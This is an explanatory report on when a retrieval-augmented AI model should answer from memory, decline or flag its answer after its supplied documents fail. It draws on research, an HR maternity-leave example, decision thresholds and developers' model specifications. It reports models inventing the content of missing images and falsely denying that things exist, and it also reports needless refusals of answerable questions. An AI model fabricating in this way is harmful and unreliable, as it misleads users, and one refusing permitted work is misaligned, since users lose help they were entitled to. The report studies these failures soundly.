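# When an AI assistant should answer from memory after its supplied sources fail

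## What does it mean for an assistant's sources to fail?

Many AI assistants answer questions from documents that someone else has chosen for them, such as a company's staff handbook or a university's lecture notes. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write text by training on a very large amount of it, and has learned many facts in the process. The documents, search results or files that the assistant is given to answer from are its supplied sources. Sometimes they don't contain the answer. The assistant can then decline, answer from what the model learned in training, search again or ask the user for help. The right choice depends partly on how the sources failed and partly on what the operator wants. The operator is the company or developer that sets up the assistant and writes its standing instructions.

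### Retrieval and memory

The usual set-up is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages and a language model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) divides this process into indexing and querying. Indexing usually happens in advance. Software cuts each document into chunks, an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores both. Querying starts when a user asks something. The system turns the question into numbers in the same way and keeps the few chunks whose numbers are closest. Often another model reorders them, and a further step trims them to fit the prompt. The language model then receives the question and the remaining chunks and writes the answer.

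The name goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and fetched a handful for each question. One of their two versions estimates the probability of an answer y to a question x by summing over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The term p(z | x) is the weight that the search gives a passage z, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the language model writes y when given that passage. The output y need not come from z, because the model also has facts stored in its parameters and can use them to fill in what the passage lacks.

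Lewis and colleagues called those facts parametric memory, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Memory, for short, is what a model learned in training and can state without any document. They observed their own system using it. Once the system had begun a book title with "The Sun", it stopped relying on any particular passage, and a plain language model with no passages completed the title as *The Sun Also Rises*. On one set of questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage held the answer, while a system that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero in those cases.

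An assistant's memory has two limits. First, it stops changing when training ends, which *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey, gives as a key reason for adding retrieval. For example, *Ansari* (2026), an account of an Islamic question-answering assistant after 140,000 conversations, reports that the assistant gave users the previous year's Ramadan dates. Second, memory cannot contain what never appeared in the training text.

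An employee in the UK asks the company's HR assistant how long maternity leave is by law and how much of it the firm pays in full. The search returns handbook pages that cover neither point. The legal length of leave is a public fact. The UK government's page *Maternity pay and leave* gives 52 weeks, split into 26 weeks of ordinary leave and 26 of additional leave, and the *Statutory Payments Manual*, an internal guide from the tax authority, HMRC, adds that length of service makes no difference. This figure very likely appeared many times in the model's training data, and the employee can confirm it on the government's site in a minute.

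Whether an employee gets full pay during maternity leave depends on the employer, which may have a scheme more generous than the statutory one. *Statutory Maternity Leave*, a page on Northern Ireland's official information site, nidirect, advises employees to check the contract or staff handbook, or to ask. Training on public text does not teach a model one firm's private terms. An assistant might offer the statutory terms instead. *Statutory Maternity Pay and Leave*, the government's guide for employers, sets these out as up to 39 weeks of pay, usually six weeks at 90% of average earnings and then a lower weekly rate capped at £194.32. Those figures would not answer the employee's question, and the weekly rate is the kind of number that goes out of date in a model's memory.

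### How sources fail

Perhaps nobody ever wrote the fact down. Barnett and colleagues call this missing content. A well-behaved system replies that it does not know, but a question close to the subject of the documents can lead a system to answer anyway. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those used in industry and sorted its mistakes into sixteen types. In one case, the question was how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company "did not raise any funds". This is a premise denial, in which a system asserts without support that something does not exist instead of admitting that it does not know. The HR assistant would make this error if it told the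 employee that the firm offers nothing beyond statutory pay.

Sometimes the fact is in the collection, but the search misses it. Leung and colleagues asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer referred to "the country" and never named the Philippines, so the search ranked it too low. In another of their cases, the search found a defendant's sentence, but the reordering step pushed it below the cut-off and the model never received it. Such misses can account for most of a system's errors. In *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026), 149 of 200 wrong answers from one system occurred because the search had not retrieved the evidence. Fetching more passages helps only up to a point. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), fetching more found the right evidence more often, but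 answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined.

When a fact is missing from the pages the assistant received, it can't determine from them whether the search missed the fact or nobody recorded it. So it can honestly tell the employee that those pages do not cover full pay, but not that the handbook doesn't cover it, let alone that the firm has no policy.

Sometimes the file never arrives, because an upload fails or the user forgets the attachment. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. More often than not, the models described the missing images in confident detail, including invented car licence plates and melanoma diagnoses. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Input_file unreliable on inlined (data:) content (post 2026-02 update)*, gpetit describes a better response to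 a missing text file, in which the model asked the user to paste the text.

Partial coverage is harder to notice because the sources do contain part of the answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the university requires and whether a grade average is high enough. The assistant's material covers the degree and the English score but not the grade average. If the assistant supplied a plausible figure for the grade average, it would look no different to the student from the two answers based on the material.

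Finally, the supplied text may be unreliable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which draws on more than 150 papers, lists outdated and contradictory documents among RAG failures, and *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) adds adversarial documents, which somebody planted to mislead. The HR search might return two editions of the handbook, one with eight weeks at full pay and the other with twelve. Or it might return only the old edition, with no indication that the firm has since changed its terms.

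### When a context is sufficient

Telling these situations apart requires a standard for when sources are good enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard that much later work uses. It defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the supplied sources. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The sources must contain everything necessary for a definite answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information is insufficient.

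A passage can be on topic without containing enough information to answer the question. If the question is where Bob was born, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is on topic but doesn't answer it. If the context also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it is sufficient. Another of the paper's examples asks which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the context also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

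Search engines for RAG rank passages by closeness to the question, so this kind of near miss ranks high. A handbook page headed "Maternity leave" that explains whom to notify, and by when, will rank high for the employee's question but answer neither half of it. Near misses can also mislead the system. When Leung and colleagues asked which stock exchange a company traded on, the passages mentioned New York but did not contain the answer, and the system named the New York Stock Exchange.

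Under this definition, a context can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong. If the old handbook promises eight weeks at full pay and the firm now gives twelve, the old page is still sufficient because it gives a definite answer. Joren and colleagues chose this definition deliberately. An assistant in use has no answer key, so it couldn't apply a test that depended on knowing the true answer. They also wanted their results to hold up despite mistakes in the answer keys of research datasets. But sufficiency doesn't guarantee truth, so an assistant that checks only for sufficiency will accept an outdated document.

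Their label is also all or nothing, so a context that covers one half of a two-part question counts as insufficient. That is too coarse for the HR assistant. Applying the test to each part separately is more useful.

### Four cases and six responses

Sources can be sufficient or not, and the model's memory can be reliable on the point or not. Crossing the two gives four cases.

| | Memory reliable | Memory unreliable |
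|---|---|---|
| **Sources sufficient** | Either store could supply an answer; trouble arises if they disagree | The case RAG exists for: the answer has to come from the sources |
| **Sources insufficient** | Only memory can supply the answer (length of statutory leave) | Neither store can supply it (weeks at full pay) |

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sorted real questions into a similar grid to build training data. To test memory, they had a model answer each question several times without passages and counted the question as known if enough answers were right. To test the sources, they had a stronger model judge whether the passages contained or directly implied the correct answer. This second test is stricter than sufficient context, because a passage with a wrong answer fails it.

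For Llama-2-13B, a small model from 2023, the share of questions that could be answered only from memory was about 18% on TriviaQA and about 3% on Natural Questions. This share depends on the model and on what people ask, so there is no general figure. For questions about a firm's private terms, it should be close to zero.

An assistant can fail to use knowledge it reliably remembers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that correctly named the team Colin Kaepernick played for when it had no documents. When it was given retrieved passages and told to use only those, it replied that it didn't have enough information. The model was following a documents-only instruction, which is an operator's instruction to answer only from the supplied sources.

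When the sources are insufficient, the assistant has six possible responses:

- It can decline, telling the employee that the answer is not available. For full pay this is accurate. For the length of leave it is over-declining, if the model could have answered correctly.
- It can give a flagged memory answer: 52 weeks, with a statement that the figure does not come from the handbook pages, how sure the assistant is, and where to confirm it.
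- It can give an unflagged memory answer: 52 weeks, and nothing about where the figure came from. The employee will probably assume the handbook.
- It can search again, perhaps for "enhanced maternity pay". Classic RAG retrieves once and then writes, as the survey *SoK* (2026) explains, but newer systems can run further searches when the evidence looks thin.
- It can ask the employee to upload the maternity policy, or to clear up an ambiguity in the question.
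- It can give a mixed answer that treats each part of the question separately.

A mixed answer to the HR question might be: "Statutory maternity leave in the UK is 52 weeks. I'm confident of this from general knowledge, not from the handbook pages I received, and you can confirm it on the government's website. Those pages don't cover how many weeks the company pays in full, so you could check your contract or ask HR."

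### False answers and grounding violations

Suppose the operator has given the HR assistant a documents-only instruction, and it replies "52 weeks" without support in its sources. The answer is true, but it is a grounding violation because the assistant was meant to use only those sources. If the assistant instead finds the old handbook page and faithfully repeats its eight weeks at full pay, the answer is false but involves no grounding violation. People often call both faults "hallucination", but they need different remedies. A better handbook would correct the false answer but wouldn't stop an assistant from ignoring its instructions.

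In Mohammadi's scoring, a judge model reads the material, the question and the response, and marks each part of the response only for whether the material supports it. An added claim therefore counts against the assistant even if it is true or hedged. By that standard, the flagged "52 weeks" still violates a documents-only instruction, although it is far more honest than giving the figure without a flag. The flagged answer is not a violation if there is no such instruction.

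Grounding violations can also be very small. Mohammadi found that models turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement of 6.5. An HR assistant does the same if *most* employees get twelve weeks at full pay under the handbook and the assistant tells one employee that she will get twelve. She may well get twelve, but that doesn't follow from the handbook.

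## When is an answer from memory worth giving?

An answer from memory can help the reader or mislead them, while declining does neither. Whether to answer therefore depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k and declining scores 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). Answering is at least as good as declining when

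p ≥ k / (k + 1)

The number k is how many correct answers it takes to make up for one wrong answer. If k is 4, the threshold is 0.8, because an assistant that gives five answers, each with a 0.8 chance of being right, will on average get four right and one wrong, for a total score of zero.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the idea of answering only when confident enough to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied the idea to language models. They proposed that test questions include an explicit instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. A confidence target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target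 of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, expresses the same incentive as a reward for declining. If declining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

Suppose k = 4 for the employee who asks the HR assistant how long maternity leave is by law and how many weeks the firm pays in full. If the model has a 0.95 chance of being right about the law, answering that part scores 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75. On full pay, the model can only guess at a typical figure, with perhaps a 0.15 chance of being right, so answering scores 0.15 − 4 × 0.85 = −3.25. Answering both parts from memory would score −2.5, and declining both would score 0. A mixed answer, which gives the legal figure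 and declines the other part, would score 0.75.

Choosing k is harder than applying it. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. They also note that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but that ranking is consistent with any threshold between 0 and 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This matters more for a public test than for an HR assistant, whose operator knows roughly who will ask and what they will do with the reply.

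A rough value of k is often enough. If the model has a 0.95 chance of being right, answering is worthwhile for any k up to 19. At 0.15, it is worthwhile only if k is below about 0.18, which would mean that wrong answers hardly matter. The exact value matters mainly when the model is moderately sure.

### Flags, prohibitions and the cost of declining

The basic rule assumes that readers take every answer at face value and that nobody has forbidden answers from memory. Neither Kalai paper extends the rule to flags or documents-only instructions, so the extensions below are original to this report.

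Suppose a flag leads readers to catch a wrong answer with probability c before they act on it. Ignoring the time they spend checking, the expected penalty for a wrong answer falls from k to k(1 − c). With k = 4 and c = 0.5, the penalty is 2 and the threshold for answering drops to 2/3. A flag can therefore make a borderline answer worth giving: one with a 0.7 chance of being right scores −0.5 without a flag and +0.1 with one. The guess about the firm's own policy still scores −1.55 with a flag, so it remains not worth giving.

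This calculation also assumes that readers keep every right answer. They might instead throw out half of all flagged answers, whether right or wrong. A right answer would then be worth only 0.5 on average, a wrong one would cost 2, and the threshold would return to 0.8. A flag lowers the threshold only if it helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a good reason to include somewhere to check. How much real readers heed flags is an empirical question.

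Operators can also forbid memory answers. If breaking that rule lowers the score by g whether or not the answer is right, the expected score is p − k(1 − p) − g, and the threshold rises to (k + g)/(k + 1). Once g reaches 1, even an answer that is certain to be right does no better than declining, so no memory answer is worth giving. An operator who means a documents-only instruction strictly has in effect set g at 1 or more.

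Declining may also inconvenience the employee, who then has to write to HR and wait. If that inconvenience counts as a loss of d, the threshold falls to (k − d)/(k + 1).

| Situation, with k = 4 | Chance of being right needed to answer |
|---|---|
| No flag and no prohibition | 0.80 |
| Flag; readers catch half of the wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Flag; readers discard half of all answers, right or wrong | 0.80 |
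| Leaving the documents costs 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Leaving the documents costs 0.5, but a flag catches half of the wrong answers | 0.83 |
| Leaving the documents costs 1 | 1.00 |
| Declining costs 0.5 | 0.70 |

### Estimating the chance of being right

To use the rule, an assistant or its designer needs an estimate of p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores models by an equivalent rule. It points out that this scoring gives models an incentive to decline when unsure but does not ensure that they can accurately estimate their chance of being right.

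How often a fact appears in training data gives some guidance. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the share of facts a model gets wrong after its first stage of training will be roughly equal to or greater than the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. The legal length of maternity leave is more like a capital, but one firm's terms are like a birthday that was never published. Repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones recur on websites and CVs.

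Models are also poor at applying a threshold. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

Moon tested twelve versions of small open models and found that they barely responded to the stated threshold. When Moon limited replies to an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often the models declined by less than one percentage point. In a separate test, Moon gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it, and they still barely took the threshold into account. Larger models may do better, since the ones that Kalai and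 colleagues tested at least moved in the right direction. But an operator can't rely on writing "answer only if you are 80% sure" into the standing instructions. The rule is more useful for deciding in advance which kinds of question should get an answer from memory.

### The case for declining

The argument for declining whenever the documents fall short has three premises:

1. Readers trust the assistant's answers because of the documents behind them.
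2. Memory doesn't contain private facts, and its public facts go out of date.
3. Readers cannot tell a memory answer from one that the documents support.

If all three hold, some memory answers will be wrong and readers will give them the trust that the documents have earned.

Trust does depend on the documents in the HR case. An employee uses the firm's assistant instead of a public chatbot because she expects it to report the firm's terms. But someone who uploads a single PDF to a general assistant may also be happy with answers from the model's memory. So trust depends on the documents for only some products, and the operator can usually tell which.

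The point about private and outdated facts is strongest where rules change often or depend on personal circumstances. Mohammadi gives the examples of immigration and admissions advice, where a figure stated confidently from memory may be out of date or wrong for that user. One objection is that many facts are public and stable, and that the threshold rule already does what the premise requires because private and fast-changing facts have a low p.

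A defender of declining can reply that this depends entirely on an estimate of p, and models handle such estimates badly. A blanket ban needs no such estimate. Wu (2026) makes this argument in *Never the Number* for a related kind of system, one that turns ordinary questions into database queries. Wu led work on a tool that ran for about two years and served sales staff who could not read the queries. It matched each question to one of a few thousand templates, asked the user to confirm the wording and declined if nothing matched. Wu calls this structural abstention. The tool declined because it had no way to express the question, not because a confidence score was too low.

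Wu's tool answers fewer questions as a result, and Wu recommends this tradeoff only when users take the output as fact and can't check it, their questions recur in a few familiar forms, and errors do more harm than refusals. Wu accepts that refusals do more harm in brainstorming or casual exploration. Joren and colleagues likewise call it heavy-handed to decline every time the context is insufficient, because models get some of those questions right. A documents-only assistant is also less reliable than Wu's tool in one respect, because a language model still has to judge whether the pages contain the answer, and it can be wrong.

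The remaining premise concerns whether readers can tell which answers to rely on. In Mohammadi's admissions example, a figure from memory would look just like the answers based on the material. Wu gives the example of a system that is right 85% of the time but cannot indicate which answers are right. Its user is left with all the uncertainty and no longer has an analyst to ask.

Flagging an answer as coming from memory addresses this directly. The best reply is that flags get lost. The employee may copy "52 weeks" into an email to her manager and leave out the sentence about where it came from. In the rule, c is then lower than the operator supposed. The lower c would not change the decision in a case like the statutory figure, where p is 0.95, but it would if p were 0.7. The argument for declining therefore holds for unflagged memory answers in products that readers trust for their documents,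 but for flagged answers it depends on the values of p and c.

### The case for a flagged memory answer

People who favor answering from memory argue that such answers are often right. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions whose context was insufficient. They think knowledge from training explains most of this result, but some questions were yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance of being right, and others came with passages that supplied part of what the model lacked.

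Those figures support answering selectively, as the threshold rule recommends, rather than answering everything. With k = 4, a model that answers 62% of questions correctly comes out ahead only if it gets no more than 15.5% wrong and declines the rest. The questions also came from public research datasets, and an HR assistant will get a larger share of questions that no public text answers.

When an assistant declines a question it could have answered correctly, the employee emails HR or gives up, and nothing appears in the operator's error log, whereas a wrong answer may produce a complaint. *FinCutBench* (2026) gives some idea of the tradeoff between avoiding errors and losing correct answers. It tested five models on 1,800 multiple-choice financial questions from January to September 2026, with and without an "I don't know" option. With the option, all five were more accurate on the questions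 they chose to answer but gave fewer correct answers overall. Some of the lost answers would have been lucky guesses among four choices, so the raw figures overstate how much real knowledge was lost.

The effect of a documents-only instruction on accuracy has proved difficult to measure. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compared strict and permissive prompts on 125 questions about knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Strict prompts lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points under one method of extracting answers from the models' replies, but raised it by 3.9 points under another method applied to the same replies. Both results were statistically significant. Under both methods, strict prompts compared least favorably on questions that the models could answer without the graph. This would be expected if the instruction held back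 useful knowledge, but the size of the effect varied so much between methods that the paper does not accept that explanation. These results don't yet support a general figure for how much accuracy a documents-only instruction loses.

Wu points out that users can see when an assistant declines to answer, but not when a number it gives is wrong. Users don't set the policy, however, and operators can count unnecessary refusals by testing with both questions that have answers and questions that don't. A simple model for such a test is the pilot of *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people recall their conversations. Each session included five kinds of question with an answer in the recorded conversation and one kind about something the assistant had never captured.

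Finally, supporters say that a user who gets a refusal will turn to a less careful tool. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from actual users. Even users who do switch may not be worse off. If the employee asks a public chatbot about statutory leave, she may get the same 52 weeks from the same sort of memory, and she will know that the answer did not come from her employer's handbook. The worry is stronger for the question about full pay, because a chatbot without the handbook might offer a typical figure, while the HR assistant could have explained that the pages don't cover the point and sent her to her contract.

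One objection to flags is that an assistant may attach one to every guess if a disclaimer excuses any error. It could, for example, invent the firm's maternity policy and preface it with "I'm not certain, but". Operators can prevent this by enforcing the threshold, which a flag with c = 0.5 lowers only from 0.8 to 2/3.

### Hard cases

A documents-only instruction can't rule out everything the assistant learned in training, because reading a document takes vocabulary and general knowledge. Suppose the handbook gives full pay "throughout ordinary maternity leave" without stating the number of weeks. The answer is 26 weeks, but working that out requires knowing how long ordinary leave lasts. This context is insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, because the question needs specialised knowledge that the context does not contain.

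Their examples show that the model can fill some of these gaps by inference but needs memory for others. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context described it as a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, so the model only had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. Another question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played on a television show. The context listed actresses but no television roles, so the model had to remember the role.

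The inference about Mickey Mouse is close to ordinary reading comprehension, whereas the television role is a new fact. A workable test is whether a reader might reasonably want to check the missing piece. If not, using it is part of reading the documents and should not count as a breach. If so, the assistant should flag only that piece: "The handbook gives full pay throughout ordinary maternity leave. By law that is 26 weeks, though that figure comes from my general knowledge." Under a strict documents-only instruction, the assistant can quote the handbook's wording and leave out the number.

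k is higher for medical and legal questions. If a wrong answer would do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.99. A model with a 0.95 chance of being right would then score −4 on average, though the same confidence was more than enough for the HR question, where k was 4. The model also has to estimate p as the chance that the answer is right for the person asking. Statutory leave of 52 weeks applies to employees but not to self-employed contractors, so a model can recall the law correctly and still mislead a contractor.

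But declining can be dangerous as well. For example, an assistant that answers from a medicine's leaflet might hear from a parent whose child has swallowed the tablets, when the leaflet pages do not cover overdoses. Advice to call the emergency services would come from memory, but it is almost certainly right. If declining is half as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold with k = 99 falls to about 0.5. A remembered figure for how many tablets a child can safely take is riskier, because the assistant is less likely to have it right and the parent might rely on it instead of calling. Operators do better to set k for each kind of question than to set one value for all of medicine or law.

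A document can answer a question by leaving something out. If a handbook page lists every office with a nursery and Leeds is not on it, the sources support answering that Leeds has no nursery, and declining to answer would be too cautious. But an omission supports an answer only if the list is complete and current and the assistant has all of it. A search can easily return only part of a list.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) show how this goes wrong. They gave models pages from a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*, as it stood on 31 March 2025, and asked about features that the wiki documented later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item" and would provide no points, but the correct answer was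 4. Gemma 4 31B gave a better response, explaining that the pages listed only the other four types and that it would need to know whether the copper version existed.

An item's absence from a list means less when the list only describes something than when it determines it. The wiki describes a game that its developers keep changing, so an item can exist before any page mentions it. A list of approved suppliers determines who is approved, so a company missing from the current edition is not approved. For a descriptive list, the safe answer gives the list's date and says only that the item isn't included: "The list I have is from March 2025 and doesn't include it." Saying that the item doesn't exist goes beyond what the list shows, so it should require the same confidence as any other answer from memory.

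The last case is an answer that another program uses and no person reads. A person may notice a false denial because they already know that a law has just passed or that a game has a new item, but Thakur and colleagues warn that an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, may not. Wu adds that a later figure can correct a wrong one, but an agent's action is harder to undo. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, also prefers "I do not know" to a fluent guess when an agent will act on the reply. Yet two of the three leading models in its comparison nearly always guessed when they could not answer a factual question correctly.

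In the rule, k is higher here and c may be zero. Suppose a payroll program requests the number of weeks at full pay from the HR assistant, and its field accepts only a number. If the assistant replies "probably twelve, but please confirm with HR", the program stores 12 and drops the rest. The flag has no effect, so the threshold goes back to k/(k + 1).

The operator can fix part of this by adding fields for the value's source and the assistant's confidence, and by having the program send every answer from memory to a person for review. That check would be more dependable than a reader's attention, but it would lose most of the time automation was supposed to save. Wu's stricter design would never let a language model supply the value. For a number that changes somebody's pay, an empty field is the better default, because the payroll program can detect it and request the number from HR.

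## What do AI developers and deploying organisations expect?

An operator can forbid answers from memory, but many operators give no instruction about it. The assistant's behaviour then depends on the rules its developer trained it to follow and on the default settings of the product the operator bought. If an answer is wrong, a court may also decide what duty the operator had to the reader.

### The order of authority

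The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. From highest to lowest, the levels are a few rules that nobody can change, OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's requests, and guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. The "developer" is the operator, meaning the company that builds a product on the model. Retrieved passages and other quoted text have no authority.

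Under this order, a firm's documents-only instruction holds even if the employee tells the HR assistant to ignore the handbook and answer from memory. OpenAI's closest example is a maths tutor whose developer allows hints but not full solutions. When the student demands a full solution, the approved reply offers another hint. If the firm allows general knowledge, the employee can still limit the assistant to the handbook, because doing so is consistent with both instructions.

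If a sentence inside the handbook tells staff to rely on no other source, it is evidence of what the firm wants, but it doesn't bind the model as an instruction would. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add an October 2025 qualification that a model may, in some cases, give relevant tool outputs implicit authority when this fits what the user intends.

OpenAI has since organised the Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, and announced this version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

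OpenAI argues that operators should be able to withhold a correct and useful answer because those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That may work for shopping assistants, but an employee can't switch to another firm's HR assistant, so competition does little to correct an overly strict one. Even so, the model isn't free to lift the restriction just because doing so might benefit employees. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own.

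*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for Anthropic's Claude models, leads to much the same result. It compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose instructions a new employee would follow without being given reasons, as long as a legitimate business reason is plausible. In one example, an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would comply. An instruction to answer only from supplied documents is easier to justify, since the reasons for it are obvious.

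Anthropic also sets minimum protections for users that operators can't remove. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also refer people to emergency services when life is at risk. The parent whose child has swallowed tablets should therefore get the emergency advice even from an assistant restricted to answering from a medicine's leaflet.

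OpenAI similarly asks a model that can't carry out an instruction to say so explicitly, then follow the remaining instructions. In the employee's case, an assistant shouldn't answer the question about statutory leave and quietly skip the one about full pay. According to its release notes, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

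### Confidence and source

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's ranking of right answers, wrong answers and no answer also covers hedging. The order from best to worst is: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore raises the rank of a wrong answer but lowers that of a right one.

OpenAI attaches no numbers to the ranking, but it can be illustrated with some. Suppose a hedge reduces the value of a right answer from 1 to 0.9 and the penalty for a wrong one from 4 to 2. If p is the chance of being right, the plain answer scores p − 4(1 − p) and the hedged one scores 0.9p − 2(1 − p). The two scores are equal at p ≈ 0.95, and hedging scores better only below that level. For the legal length of leave, p is about 0.95, so the two answers score almost the same.

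Another of OpenAI's examples concerns an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can memorise it. OpenAI approves of giving the hash without comment, or with an explanation that the model has memorised it because it is widespread. OpenAI treats adding "if I remember correctly" as a minor fault, because the hedge adds doubt without useful information. The model has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so the approved reply expresses uncertainty and recommends a tool.

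These rules concern confidence, whereas flagging an answer as coming from memory also discloses its source. The difference matters when the assistant has been given documents. The employee will assume that "52 weeks" came from the staff handbook, an assumption that someone asking a general chatbot for a hash wouldn't make. A model could be confident, correct and fully compliant with the ranking and still leave her with that false impression.

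OpenAI's rule of thumb for uncertainty offers some support for a flag. A model should communicate its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, especially when a wrong answer could do serious damage. If the employee knew that a figure didn't come from the handbook, she might well check it before planning her leave. *Claude's Constitution* supports a flag more directly, because it asks Claude to avoid creating false impressions, including through technically true statements, and to state claims with no more or less confidence than it has. But neither document contains a plain rule that an answer from memory must be labelled when the user expects one from documents.

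The newer Model Spec keeps the general commitment. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. But developers also face commercial pressure in the other direction. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised an update to a ChatGPT model partly for reducing unnecessary caveats and dead ends. Removing caveats that tell the reader nothing is an improvement, but a label saying that a figure came from memory can look much like an unnecessary caveat.

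OpenAI prefers that a model look up better information when it can. If a user asks for the population of Paraguay, OpenAI approves of searching the web and counts answering with a remembered 2022 census figure as a violation, because that figure is probably out of date. A remembered weekly rate of statutory maternity pay is probably out of date too. More generally, OpenAI wants a model to fill gaps from files and the web first and to ask the user only if it is still uncertain.

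OpenAI gives two examples in which the assistant can't read what the user shows it. In one, a user uploads a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The approved reply explains that the label is illegible and asks for the medicine's name. OpenAI counts both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen as violations. In the other, glare hides a printed paragraph, and the approved reply asks the user to adjust the page or read it aloud. By analogy, an HR assistant that receives an unreadable scan of the maternity policy should ask for a better copy.

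Asking a clarifying question is less useful when a program receives the reply. OpenAI notes that a model used through its programming interface can't determine whether there is a separate human user. In one example, a developer wants code translated and the output must contain only code. Asking which environment the code will run in would break that format, so the approved reply states its assumption in a code comment. An HR assistant that feeds a payroll program needs an equivalent place for its caveats, and the operator has to provide one.

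### When the operator's instruction is silent

Suppose the firm's standing instructions read, in full: "You are the HR assistant for our staff. Relevant handbook pages appear below." This wording leaves it unclear whether the firm meant the pages as the only permitted source or added them because the model couldn't otherwise know the firm's own terms.

Both developers tell their models to work out the purpose of such an instruction. In an example from OpenAI, the standing instructions describe an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for sports news. The instructions don't forbid sports, but in the approved reply the model declines because the request goes against their spirit. By contrast, *Claude's Constitution* says that if an operator has set Claude up to support one software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can usually help, since the operator would probably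 want it to.

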